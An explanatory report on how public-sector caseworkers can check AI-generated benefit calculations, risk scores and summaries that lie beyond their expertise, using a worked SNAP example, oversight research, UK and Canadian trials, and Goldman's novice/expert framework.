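# How public-sector staff check AI-generated assessments outside their own expertise

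## What are staff asked to check, and why can it lie beyond their expertise?

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to calculate benefits, answer questions about eligibility, score cases for risk and draft decisions. They usually rely on a member of staff to check the result. Unemployment appeals in Nevada are one example. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and writes a ruling within 30 days. In March 2026 the state was about to give much of this work to a tool run by Google. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the software reviews everything from the hearing, looks up the relevant law and issues a ruling, which the referee must sign off on.

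When the agency ran the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents in the file. The agency's director said both problems were fixed. A referee who held the hearing has a fair chance of noticing a missing document because they were there when someone presented it. A wrong statute is harder to spot because the referee has to know or look up the correct one. The state's contract with Google requires a 90 percent success rate, so a tool that just meets its target would still give a referee a wrong ruling in about one of every ten appeals. A ruling counts as a success if state workers judge it correct, even if it contains an error they cannot spot.

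### Who does the checking

Here, "caseworker" means anyone who handles individual cases in a public service, whether deciding them for an agency or helping people apply. Caseworkers' knowledge varies a good deal.

Agency eligibility workers decide who qualifies for programmes such as the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, US food assistance once known as food stamps) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They work from pay stubs, rent, household size and their programme's written policy. In some states, an experienced colleague rechecks the case before any money goes out, which is called preauthorization review.

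Unemployment insurance adjudicators spend more of their time on disputed facts. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a study that drew on Colorado's internal guide for adjudicators, gives the example of a worker fired for misconduct. The worker can lose benefits only if the conduct meets a statutory definition, which depends on how serious it was, what the worker intended and the employer's policies. Claimants often do not know which facts matter, and employers may offer a conclusion without supporting details. Much of the adjudicator's skill is knowing when there is enough information to decide.

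Clinical assessors, often nurses, judge how much care a person needs, such as how many hours of help at home. They can assess the patient but may not know how the software turns their answers into a number of hours.

Nonprofit caseworkers help people work out which programmes to apply for, but they do not decide the applications. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often supporting clients through a dozen or more complex programmes, too many for anyone to know each as well as a specialist would. Their mistakes are also hard to trace, because if a caseworker wrongly tells a family that it does not qualify, the family may never apply, and no agency will have a file to correct.

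### What they receive

An AI-generated assessment is a calculation, answer, score, classification or written appraisal of a case that an AI system produces for staff to use. The wider term, automated assessment, also includes results from fixed rules with no machine learning.

That wider group includes rule-based calculations, in which a program adds up income, subtracts deductions and arrives at a benefit amount. Where an agency has adopted rules as code, meaning legislation or policy written as a program whose every step can be inspected, a patient caseworker can follow the whole calculation. But a program can apply the wrong rule even when its arithmetic is correct. *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (States Newsroom, 2026) reports that MiDAS, the state's 2013 unemployment fraud system, created discrepancies by averaging claimants' income instead of using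 individual paychecks.

A risk score estimates how likely an outcome is, such as long-term unemployment, harm to a child or a mistake in a benefit payment, but it comes without a reason that a caseworker could test. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a model that predicts payment errors from household size, income, deductions, housing costs, benefit size and the time since the household's last approval. A reviewer who opens a high-scoring case must search for an error that may not exist. The study also considers a design in which a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, reads the case file and flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage figure that does not match the pay stub. A specific discrepancy is much easier to check, but such a system cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

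LLMs also answer caseworkers' policy questions, such as those about a client's eligibility. The answer comes back as a paragraph, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, assesses a chatbot of this kind built by Nava Labs. General-purpose models still make many mistakes in this field. As of 12 October 2026, the best model scored 76.93% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people navigate SNAP.

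Finally, staff check drafts and summaries, such as the Nevada ruling. A draft at least shows its reasoning. A summary is hard to check because its worst fault may be an omission, which the caseworker can find only by reading the file that the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

### Where the knowledge runs out

The expertise gap is the difference between the knowledge an assessment draws on and what its reviewer knows. It has three main sources, and a single case can involve all of them.

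Staff may have to check a point of law from another programme. An unemployment adjudicator, for example, may need to know whether the state can deduct a claimant's old SNAP debt from the weekly payment, which has little to do with why the claimant lost a job. The law also varies by state. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), which tests AI tools on unemployment law, describes fifty separate statutory frameworks that treat similar concepts through different provisions, definitions and exceptions. A provision from the wrong framework may therefore look plausible to someone who does not work with the right one. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* notes that even slight differences in how people report income on separate aid applications can cost them benefits for which they qualify.

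Another is professional knowledge, such as medicine or social work. A physician with long experience of a disease is better able than a novice to notice a diagnostic system's mistake, and an eligibility worker reading a medical summary is less able than either. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, in which LLMs could help trace themes through a family's case notes but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the goals set for the family, especially in complex cases. That took discretion grounded in social work practice. A reviewer without social work training would have trouble seeing which relevant notes the LLM had left out.

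The remaining source is the system's statistics. Suppose that 10 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, and that a system catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags one in ten of the honest claims. It will flag 108 claims, 99 of them honest. A caseworker who hears only that the system "catches 90% of fraud" will probably treat each flag as strong evidence, although only about one in twelve is correct. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted by States Newsroom, points out that actual fraud rates are low, so detection tools produce many false positives. Staff need to know how often flags are wrong to judge how much to trust a flag, but agencies do not always publish this. According to Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Michigan has not disclosed it for the AI tool that now reads its SNAP cases.

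Sometimes nobody in the agency understands how the system works, so an assessor who doubts a result has no colleague to ask. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm it used to set Medicaid home-care benefits, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

### What a check has to achieve

Verification means establishing that an assessment is correct using evidence independent of the system that produced it. For example, a caseworker can verify a wage figure by comparing it with the pay stub. Finding the system's explanation sensible does not verify the result, because both come from the same source. A caseworker who finds an error can override the system by making a different decision. One who cannot tell whether the assessment is correct may be able to escalate the case or question to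 someone with the expertise to decide it.

Staff can over-rely on a system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, a tendency to accept automated advice despite signs that it is wrong, leads to over-reliance. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that this bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, made the same point about the appeals tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Research has found both people who missed errors in this way and operators who caught them.

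Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, reject or stop its outputs. Sterz and colleagues assume that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective only under four conditions. The casework examples in the table are illustrations.

| Condition | What it means | How it can fail in casework |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | A caseworker can click "reject", but the agency acts on the result anyway |
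| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when | A referee does not know the statute that the draft should have cited |
| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive | A reviewer's mind wanders after a long run of correct results |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim | A worker avoids overrides because each one means writing a report |

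The expertise gap is a failure of epistemic access, and meeting the other conditions for oversight does not make up for it. A conscientious reviewer with plenty of time and full power to reject an assessment will still approve a wrong one if nothing in it looks wrong to them. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, and they deliberately leave "enough" open because it varies with the context. That is reasonable for a definition, but it leaves an agency with the hard task of working out how much a particular caseworker needs to know about a particular output.

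On their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Michigan's health department says that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision made with its AI tool. If a specialist cannot tell whether the tool is right, then on this view the department has given them a responsibility they are not in a position to bear morally, although the law applies its own tests.

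### Why the question is pressing in 2026

US states are adopting these tools quickly. Michigan's system checks SNAP cases for errors before approval. By the state's own account, it carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake also reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on software that gives potential SNAP errors a risk score, that West Virginia has bought the same product and that Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people start an unemployment claim. Interest extends beyond the United States, and OECD's *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* covers uses ranging from informing people about benefits to determining eligibility and identifying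 undue payments.

Money explains much of the hurry. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but a 2025 budget law, known as H.R. 1, will make states with a payment error rate of 6% or more pay 5, 10 or 15% of that cost. In most cases the charge can begin on 1 October 2027. The federal agriculture department (USDA, 2026) announced in June that the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in improper payments. On those figures, 35 states could have to contribute. Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, reports that a bill published on 6 December would postpone the charge until fiscal year 2030, but Congress has not yet passed it. States have pressed for a delay partly because new technology and staff training take time, according to Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to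 fix SNAP errors* (2026).

AI looks attractive under this pressure, and some evidence supports using it. In simulations by Chohlas-Wood, checking cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. But the main simulation assumed that four in five flags would be correct, and that reviewers would correct four in five of the real errors they were shown. The result therefore depends on how well staff check, which the study did not test.

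The error rate measures mistakes, most of them unintentional, rather than fraud. It adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they don't cancel out. If a state issues $1,000 in benefits but pays one household $60 too much and another $60 too little, its error rate is 12%, even though it spent the right total. The national rate in fiscal year 2024 was 10.93%, made up of 9.26 percentage points of overpayments and 1.67 of underpayments, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*.

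The figures come from a quality control sample, a random set of cases that state auditors re-examine each month by interviewing the households again and gathering new information. Federal reviewers then check part of each state's sample. Cases in which the state denied or ended benefits go into a separate sample with its own error rate, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. The new charge depends only on the payment error rate, so a state saves nothing under it when a caseworker notices that the system was about to deny benefits to a family that qualifies.

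## Which parts of an AI-generated assessment can a caseworker check?

A programme's overall error rate doesn't show where in a case the mistakes arise. In a recent survey of the state agencies that run SNAP, payment errors appeared to come about equally from recipients and administrators, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). Recipients' mistakes are usually wrong or missing facts. Administrators can also record facts wrongly, choose the wrong rule or misapply the right one. AI systems can make all of these mistakes, and a caseworker needs different evidence to find each kind.

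### The parts of an assessment

An assessment has up to five parts: the inputs, the choice of rule, the application of that rule to the facts, the arithmetic, and any expert judgement or prediction.

| Part | Example | What would verify it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Date of birth, pension, rent | Documents, or the applicant's answers in an interview | How to read the documents, and which facts the programme needs |
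| Choice of rule | Using the rules for people aged 60 or over | The regulation or the state's manual | That the rule exists, and when it applies |
| Application to the facts | Counting a taxi to a clinic as a medical cost | The wording of the rule, and guidance on it | How the programme interprets its terms |
| Arithmetic | Subtracting deductions from income | A second calculation | The order of the steps |
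| Expert judgement or prediction | A finding of disability, or a score for long-term unemployment | A qualified person's own look at the evidence, or outcomes across many cases | The relevant profession, or statistics |

Applying a rule can take more care than finding it. eCFR's *Income and deductions*, the online text of the federal SNAP regulation, lists the medical costs that a household can deduct. These include over-the-counter medicine approved by a licensed practitioner, health insurance premiums, and the cost of keeping a guide dog, including its food. Special diets and premiums for policies that pay a lump sum after an accident are not deductible. An AI system that sorts receipts into "medical" and "other" could misclassify any of these. A caseworker with no medical training can catch the mistake by checking the receipts against the list.

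A caseworker cannot check an expert judgement against a list. Under Texas Health and Human Services' *B-430, Households with Elderly Members or Members with a Disability*, some disability findings may need a physician's opinion, which staff obtain on a standard form. A caseworker can confirm that a physician completed the form and that it concerns the right person. If an AI system instead infers the disability from medical records, the caseworker has no physician's statement to check and cannot supply the medical opinion themselves.

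### A SNAP calculation from start to finish

Suppose a 68-year-old without a disability lives alone in one of the 48 contiguous states. Their only income is a pension of $1,300 a month. They pay $850 in rent, including utilities, and $235 in medical costs that no insurer covers. The amounts in force from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 come from USDA's August 2026 memorandum on cost-of-living adjustments. The order of the steps comes from the State of Connecticut's *Calculating Net Income and Benefit Levels*, a manual page that shows staff how to do by hand what the state's computer system normally does.

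The whole pension counts as income because the 20% deduction applies only to earnings. Subtracting the $217 standard deduction leaves $1,083. A person who is elderly or disabled can also deduct medical costs above $35 a month. Here that deduction is $200, which leaves $883.

The shelter deduction covers housing costs above half of the remaining income. Half of $883 is $441.50, so the person deducts $408.50 of the $850 rent. That gives a net income of $474.50, well below the limit of $1,330 for one person.

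SNAP expects households to spend about 30% of their own resources on food. Thirty per cent of $474.50 is $142.35, which the rules round up to $143. The maximum allotment for one person is $306, so the monthly benefit is $163.

If the system treats the same person as under 60, that person loses the medical deduction, because SNAP counts people as elderly from age 60, according to USDA guidance.

| Step | Aged 68 | Treated as under 60 |
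|---|---|---|
| Pension | $1,300.00 | $1,300.00 |
| After the standard deduction of $217 | $1,083.00 | $1,083.00 |
| After the medical deduction | $883.00 | $1,083.00 |
| Half of that income | $441.50 | $541.50 |
| Shelter deduction | $408.50 | $308.50 |
| Net income | $474.50 | $774.50 |
| 30% of net income, rounded up | $143 | $233 |
| Monthly benefit | $163 | $73 |

The mistake costs the person $90 a month, or $1,080 a year. The loss is larger than a missing $200 deduction might suggest because medical costs also affect the shelter deduction, as Food Research & Action Center's *U.S. Hunger Solutions* points out. In this case, each dollar of medical deduction lowers net income by $1.50 and so raises the benefit by 45 cents.

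Every sum in the right-hand column is correct, so a caseworker who reworks the column with a calculator will get $73 again and may feel reassured. To find the error, they have to compare the person's date of birth with the rule, which allows medical expenses from the month a person turns 60. State of Connecticut gives staff this condition in a single line.

A caseworker can check for a missing medical deduction with a date of birth and one sentence of policy, but has to think of doing so. A calculation that wrongly omits the deduction looks the same as one for someone with no medical costs. Receipts in the file would suggest the omission, but there may not be any if nobody asked the applicant about medical costs. The Food Research & Action Center describes the deduction as underused. A calculator that shows its steps would make the missing line easier to see, but the caseworker would still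 have to know that it belonged there.

Arithmetic mistakes take much less knowledge to catch. The Connecticut manual gives 30% of $100 as $30.30. In USDA's example of a two-person household, an income of $691 becomes $696 a few lines later. Anyone who redoes these sums will find the errors without knowing anything about SNAP.

The same age error can have quite different effects on other people. If the 68-year-old had no medical costs, both columns would end at $73, so a caseworker who tested the system on that case would see nothing wrong. With a pension of $1,800 and the same costs, the correct result would be the minimum benefit of $25. A system that treated the person as under 60 would apply the gross income limit of $1,729, from which elderly people are exempt, and deny the application. (Most states have adopted an option that lets them use higher income limits, so the denial would not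 follow everywhere.)

The right fix also depends on how the system got the age wrong. If someone mistyped the date of birth, the caseworker can correct it and rerun the calculation. If the date is right and the system still uses the rules for younger people, it may be underpaying every older applicant with medical costs, so the caseworker needs to report the fault as well as fix the case.

### Why nobody can verify a prediction on the day

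Suppose a system gives a jobseeker a 30% chance of still being out of work in a year. The caseworker can't check the score against the outcome when reading it, because the outcome isn't known yet. Even a year later, one jobseeker's outcome is only weak evidence of whether the score was accurate. A 30% score means that about three in ten jobseekers given that score should still be out of work, so either result is consistent with it.

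An agency can test the score only by following many people. If 1,000 jobseekers are each given a 30% chance of being out of work a year later, and 600 of them are, the scores are much too low. A caseworker who saw a dozen of those people would have trouble telling whether the model was wrong or the result was due to chance.

The agency's own response makes it harder to check a prediction against the outcome. If a high score leads to extra help and the person finds a job, nobody can observe what would have happened without the help. In child protection, a visit that prevents harm can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

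A caseworker can still check the facts that went into the score, and may know something the model did not use, such as a job offer the client received yesterday. That can be a good reason to set the score aside in a particular case, but it does not show whether 30% was a sound estimate from the information the model used.

Some risk scores concern facts that already exist, such as whether a case contains a payment error. A caseworker can look for the error, and the documents may show the same day whether there is one.

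### Text has no single standard of correctness

Competent people can disagree about what a correct written appraisal would look like. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) trace this problem to the difference between narrow and general-purpose AI. They write mainly about UK policing but expect the same difficulty in other public services.

A narrow system performs one task that its developers defined in advance, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face. The developers train it on examples labelled with the right answer, so they can count its errors and compare the error rates for different groups. General-purpose AI, which is built on LLMs, will attempt almost any task described in a prompt, and most of those tasks have no defined right answer. For example, two good summaries of an interview may have hardly a sentence in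 common. A summary may also mislead even when every statement in it is true, because it leaves out an important fact or gives too much weight to a minor one.

Relins and Birks also point to tests in which AI-written computer code that passed automatic checks was still often unfit for use. Code is relatively easy to check because a computer can run it to test whether it works. No equivalent test exists for a written account of a family's needs.

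A caseworker can check much of the content in most AI-generated assessments. A draft ruling on unemployment benefits, for example, contains dates, quotations from the hearing and references to statutes, which the caseworker can check against the file or the law. It is harder to check whether the draft gives the evidence the right weight, because two experienced adjudicators could read the same file and disagree about that.

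Relins and Birks also argue that productivity and meaningful review conflict. A person who reviews a risk score adds knowledge of the case that the model lacked, without having to repeat the model's work. A person who reviews an LLM's analysis has to know the correct analysis already or work it out. Working it out is the job the LLM was supposed to save them from doing, but if they do neither, nobody has really checked the analysis. They therefore recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are methods and evidence for judging it on specific tasks.

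### What a summary leaves out

An AI-generated summary can be wrong because it adds something false or omits something important. Staff are much better placed to notice a false addition than an omission.

*Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, covers research with 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. One of them found that an AI transcription tool had recorded suicidal ideation, although the client had never talked about it. The social worker noticed the error when checking the document because they knew what the client had talked about.

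*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar near miss from interviews about AI in UK public services. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if the social worker had not read it, the client might not have received the right care plan. This second-hand account gives no detail about the mistake and cannot show how common such errors are, but it does show that reading a summary can catch one. Interviewees can describe only errors that somebody noticed, and an omission is less likely to be noticed because it leaves no strange sentence on the page.

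*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, the Canadian child welfare study, roughly measures how much can go missing. The researchers used a small LLM that could run on a local computer, which kept the records private. The model summarised each of 6,031 case notes from 100 families, then judged whether the summary showed any work towards an activity in the family's service plan. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

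*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reports that the model agreed with the researcher less on longer cases. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
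| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model selected irrelevant notes (third column) more often than it missed relevant ones, but a caseworker reading the selected notes could fairly easily recognize the irrelevant ones and move on. The caseworker would not see the missed notes, because they are among those the caseworker never opens. Families in the wider dataset had an average of 73 notes. If half of those were relevant, a model that missed relevant notes at this rate would miss about five per family.

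The model missed some notes because it did not connect a hospital's acronym or the name of a form with mental health. For example, a family's plan might include mental health treatment, and a note might record that a hospital had put the parent "on a Form 1". A child welfare worker would probably make the connection at once, but only if they read the note.

A larger model would probably miss fewer notes, but some disagreement would remain because the professionals were sometimes unsure themselves. In one case, there was no correct label for the model to match. The plan called for the agency to engage the parents with a family mediator. The parents were in conflict, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. From a management perspective, this might not count as progress on the plan, since mediation was outside the caseworker's main duties. The researchers from the agency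 also saw a reason to count it, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family.

In the longest cases, the plans went out of date. New problems arose, such as a parent's arrest or substance use, and the caseworkers turned to those. A summary organised around the plan's goals could cover every goal accurately and still leave out the problems the caseworker was dealing with.

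Some faults appear only when someone compares many summaries, so a person who checks one summary against its sources will not see them. Social Work Today describes a study of AI summaries of care records from an English local authority, in which some models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. Summaries about men were much more likely to contain words such as "disabled" and "complex". A social worker checking one woman's summary might find it a little mild but acceptable.

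### Does checking use up the time saved?

A UK Home Office trial of an LLM that summarises asylum interviews allows a partial test of Relins and Birks's argument. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. A check of a small sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

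Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers received it, and removed from the pilot the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The finding that staff reviewed cases just as well therefore applies to summaries that had already passed an expert check. The specialists' time would also have to be subtracted from the 23 minutes that decision-makers saved per case. If the check took longer than that, the department as a whole would lose time.

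The evidence is also thin. The two pilot phases gave 60 and then 45 decision-makers access to summaries, in two units that the Home Office chose because they were available. Staff logged their own cases. Only 26 people answered the survey used in the analysis. 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some users said this limited the time they saved.

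The summary tool became operational in April 2026. A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. The answer does not mention a specialist check of each summary before use.

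Decision-makers can find omissions if they read everything, but it is less clear how they would then save 23 minutes. Users described the summary as a refresher that introduced them to the basis of the claim, and people may read a long transcript faster when they know what it is about. They may also read less of it. The published results give the minutes saved but not how much of each transcript people read, so they don't show which explanation is right. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, argues that human verification often adds to the workload. The pilot does not support that claim for decision-makers' own time, but it largely did not measure how much work verification takes.

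Results from the Home Office's other tool suggest that Relins and Birks describe the conflict too broadly. The tool searches the department's notes on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, summarises the relevant ones and gives references. Decision-makers still have to open the full note, but they saved 37 minutes per case on average, about 12 before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. Checking an answer that comes with a source can be far quicker than producing it, because finding the right passage in a large collection takes much longer than reading it. However, caseworkers can't tell from a reference whether the tool overlooked a more relevant note. This pilot was also small and relied on staff's own records.

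A caseworker can also check many of the inputs. Relins and Birks would treat any system with an LLM at one step as general-purpose AI when judging its safety. That makes sense when an agency is choosing what to test, but it is too broad to help a caseworker decide which parts of an assessment to check. If an LLM copies a pension figure from a letter into an ordinary calculation, there is only one correct figure, and the caseworker can check it against the letter on file in seconds. Finding a second letter that the LLM missed would take longer.

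This argument is strongest where the reviewer needs to know that nothing important is missing. To check a summary for omissions, the reviewer has to read the source. An agency can still benefit from the summary if it helps staff read faster or notice something they would have missed. But if the agency relies on staff to find omissions, it cannot count the time they spend reading the source as saved.

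### Questions to ask before signing

A caseworker who has to sign an assessment can ask four questions about each part of it. Each part needs its own answers because the same caseworker may be able to confirm a claimant's rent but have no way to judge their disability.

- **Do I have the inputs?** For the 68-year-old, these are the date of birth, the pension letter, the rent and the medical receipts. For a summary, they are the complete documents behind it. If a system used data that the caseworker cannot see, they cannot confirm that the data are right or even that they belong to the right person.
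- **Can I find the rule?** The caseworker should be able to point to the line that allows or refuses a deduction, in the manual or regulation itself and not in the system's paraphrase. A risk score has no such line, because the model derived its weights from past cases.
- **Could I redo this step?** This depends on time as well as skill. Most eligibility workers could redo the SNAP calculation in a few minutes. Someone with 20 minutes for a case could not reread a 50-page transcript, even if they would understand all of it.
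- **Would I notice if it were wrong?** It helps to imagine a particular mistake and ask what the page would look like. If the system had the wrong age, the $73 calculation would have no medical deduction and would otherwise look perfectly normal.

The last question is the hardest to answer because people can misjudge what they would notice. A caseworker who has never heard of the medical deduction could redo the whole calculation, get $73 and sign it with confidence.

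## What can staff go by when they cannot check the substance?

A caseworker who cannot check the substance of an assessment can still ask whether its source deserves trust. Judging a source without sharing its expertise is an old problem. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a layperson can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two apparent experts disagree. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in their opinion to judge between the experts, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could still give the novice good reason to trust one expert more than the other. A caseworker usually has only one assessment to accept or reject, but can look for the same kinds of evidence.

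| Kind of evidence | For a human expert | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well the expert supports a view and answers objections | The explanation that comes with the result |
| Agreement | Whether other experts concur | The answer of a second model |
| Appraisal by other experts | Degrees, licences and references | Benchmark scores, audits and official approval |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert | Who sells the system, and who saves money by using it |
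| Track record | How often the expert was right before | Error rates on earlier cases |

### Explanations and second opinions

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. In a draft ruling on unemployment benefits, the dismissal date is exoteric to most caseworkers, but a claim about how courts interpret "misconduct" may be esoteric. Expert arguments rest largely on esoteric statements, so a novice can rarely accept a conclusion just by following the reasoning.

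The novice can also learn something from how an expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and polish, because a skilled debater can have both without knowing the subject. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that even good rebuttals help, because he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

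This evidence is even weaker when it comes from an LLM. A person usually needs preparation to defend a wrong answer well, but an LLM can write a fluent defence of almost any answer in seconds. If a caseworker asked one to justify the 68-year-old's correct SNAP benefit of $163 and then the mistaken $73, both explanations might read well.

An explanation is still useful if it contains something the caseworker can check. For example, if the explanation for the $73 includes the claim that the applicant is under 60, the caseworker can see from the date of birth that this is wrong. In principle, the value of explanations lies in these details and not in how convincing they sound. Experiments have tested how much explanations help reviewers in practice.

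Agreement between experts seems more promising, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it counts. Suppose that expert A believes a claim, and that expert B then agrees. B's agreement adds evidence only if B is more likely to agree with A when the claim is true than when it is false:

P(B agrees | A believes it, and it is true) > P(B agrees | A believes it, and it is false)

Suppose a caseworker thinks a household has an even chance of qualifying for a benefit. Model A outputs "eligible" for 80% of the households that qualify and 20% of those that do not, so an "eligible" from A raises the chance to 80%. If model B has the same error rates and its errors are independent of A's, its agreement raises the chance to 94%. But if B repeats A's "eligible" nine times in ten whether or not the household qualifies, its agreement leaves the chance at 80%.

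Two LLMs may well make the same mistake, because their developers trained them on much of the same text. Both may have learned last year's income limit, for example. A colleague who only reads the AI's answer and finds it reasonable also gives the caseworker little new evidence. If the colleague looks up the rule, they could discover that the answer is wrong.

Levy objects that a novice cannot judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists constantly rely on each other's work, and only someone who knows their field can tell when they rely on it too much. A caseworker using two AI models similarly cannot find out what the models have in common. An agency could measure this by giving both models cases with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. Without such a test, staff should not be very reassured when two models agree.

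### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. The people who award a degree or licence are satisfied that its holder has mastered the methods and basic facts of the field. A nurse's licence is therefore some evidence of how the nurse will handle patients the examiners never saw.

A benchmark score records how many questions a system answered correctly. The system may do about as well on similar questions, but the score does not show that the system has a method that will work elsewhere. *Public Benefits Bench* concerns SNAP, so an unemployment adjudicator can learn very little from a score on it. Official approval can be even less informative if the officials looked mainly at price and data security.

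Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers sponsored by drug companies need not have lied, because interests can also distort honest opinions.

A vendor that reports the accuracy of its own system has an interest in selling it. The agency has interests too, and if it bought the system to reduce SNAP payment errors, it has little financial reason to look for wrongful denials. A caseworker can reasonably ask who tested the system and which mistakes they counted. If the tester had an interest in the result, the caseworker has reason to trust it less, but still doesn't know the true error rate.

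Goldman suggests that a track record may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Ordinary people cannot check the prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it was correct. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not. A novice can judge a mechanic the same way, by seeing whether the car runs after the repair.

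This works only if somebody eventually finds out the right answer. In casework, often nobody does, for example when a family is wrongly told it is ineligible and never applies.

Even an accurate record may come from cases unlike the one being checked. A system may have calculated benefits correctly for thousands of pensioners who live alone and still often get them wrong for self-employed parents. A new version of the model, or a change in the law, can also make last year's results a poor guide to this year's. An agency can build a relevant record by auditing a random sample of its own cases, but an individual caseworker cannot.

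Levy's broader complaint is that applying Goldman's criteria well takes expertise. He thinks people use them only to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so someone who trusts the wrong sources will apply the same criteria and go further wrong. This seems too pessimistic about the easier questions, such as who paid for a test, but he has a point about the harder ones. His argument suggests that an agency should not leave each caseworker to decide how far to trust a system. People who can judge the tests should do so and tell caseworkers what they found.

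### How Dutch law handles expert advice

Public authorities have long relied on human advisers whose work they could not fully assess. *Toetsing deskundigenadvies door de bestuursrechter* (Ouwehand, 2024), a dissertation on how Dutch courts review expert advice, discusses what Dutch lawyers call the knowledge paradox. An authority hires an expert because it lacks specialist knowledge. But it remains responsible for the decision, so it has to check the expert's work, which usually requires the knowledge it lacks.

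The Dutch *General Administrative Law Act* deals with this problem partly by requiring an authority that bases a decision on an adviser's investigation to satisfy itself that the adviser carried it out with due care (article 3:9). An official with no medical training can do much of this for a medical report by checking whether the doctor examined the person, read the hospital letters and answered the legal question. They can also notice contradictions, such as a statement that the person walks to work followed by one that they cannot walk.

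According to Ouwehand, it is not enough for the authority to trust the expert, even if it has had good experiences with that expert before. This is compatible with Goldman's high opinion of track records. A track record can show that an adviser is usually right, but the person whose benefit or permit depends on the advice is entitled to a careful investigation of their own case.

Even when article 3:9 applies, a careful doctor can still be wrong, and an official may not be able to tell. The article also covers only advisers, which the Act defines as persons or bodies that have a legal task of advising on decisions and do not work under the authority's responsibility. Software that an agency runs itself does not fit that definition. However, article 3:2 requires an authority to gather the necessary information about the relevant facts and interests whenever it prepares a decision, and Dutch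 judges have applied that duty to calculations by software.

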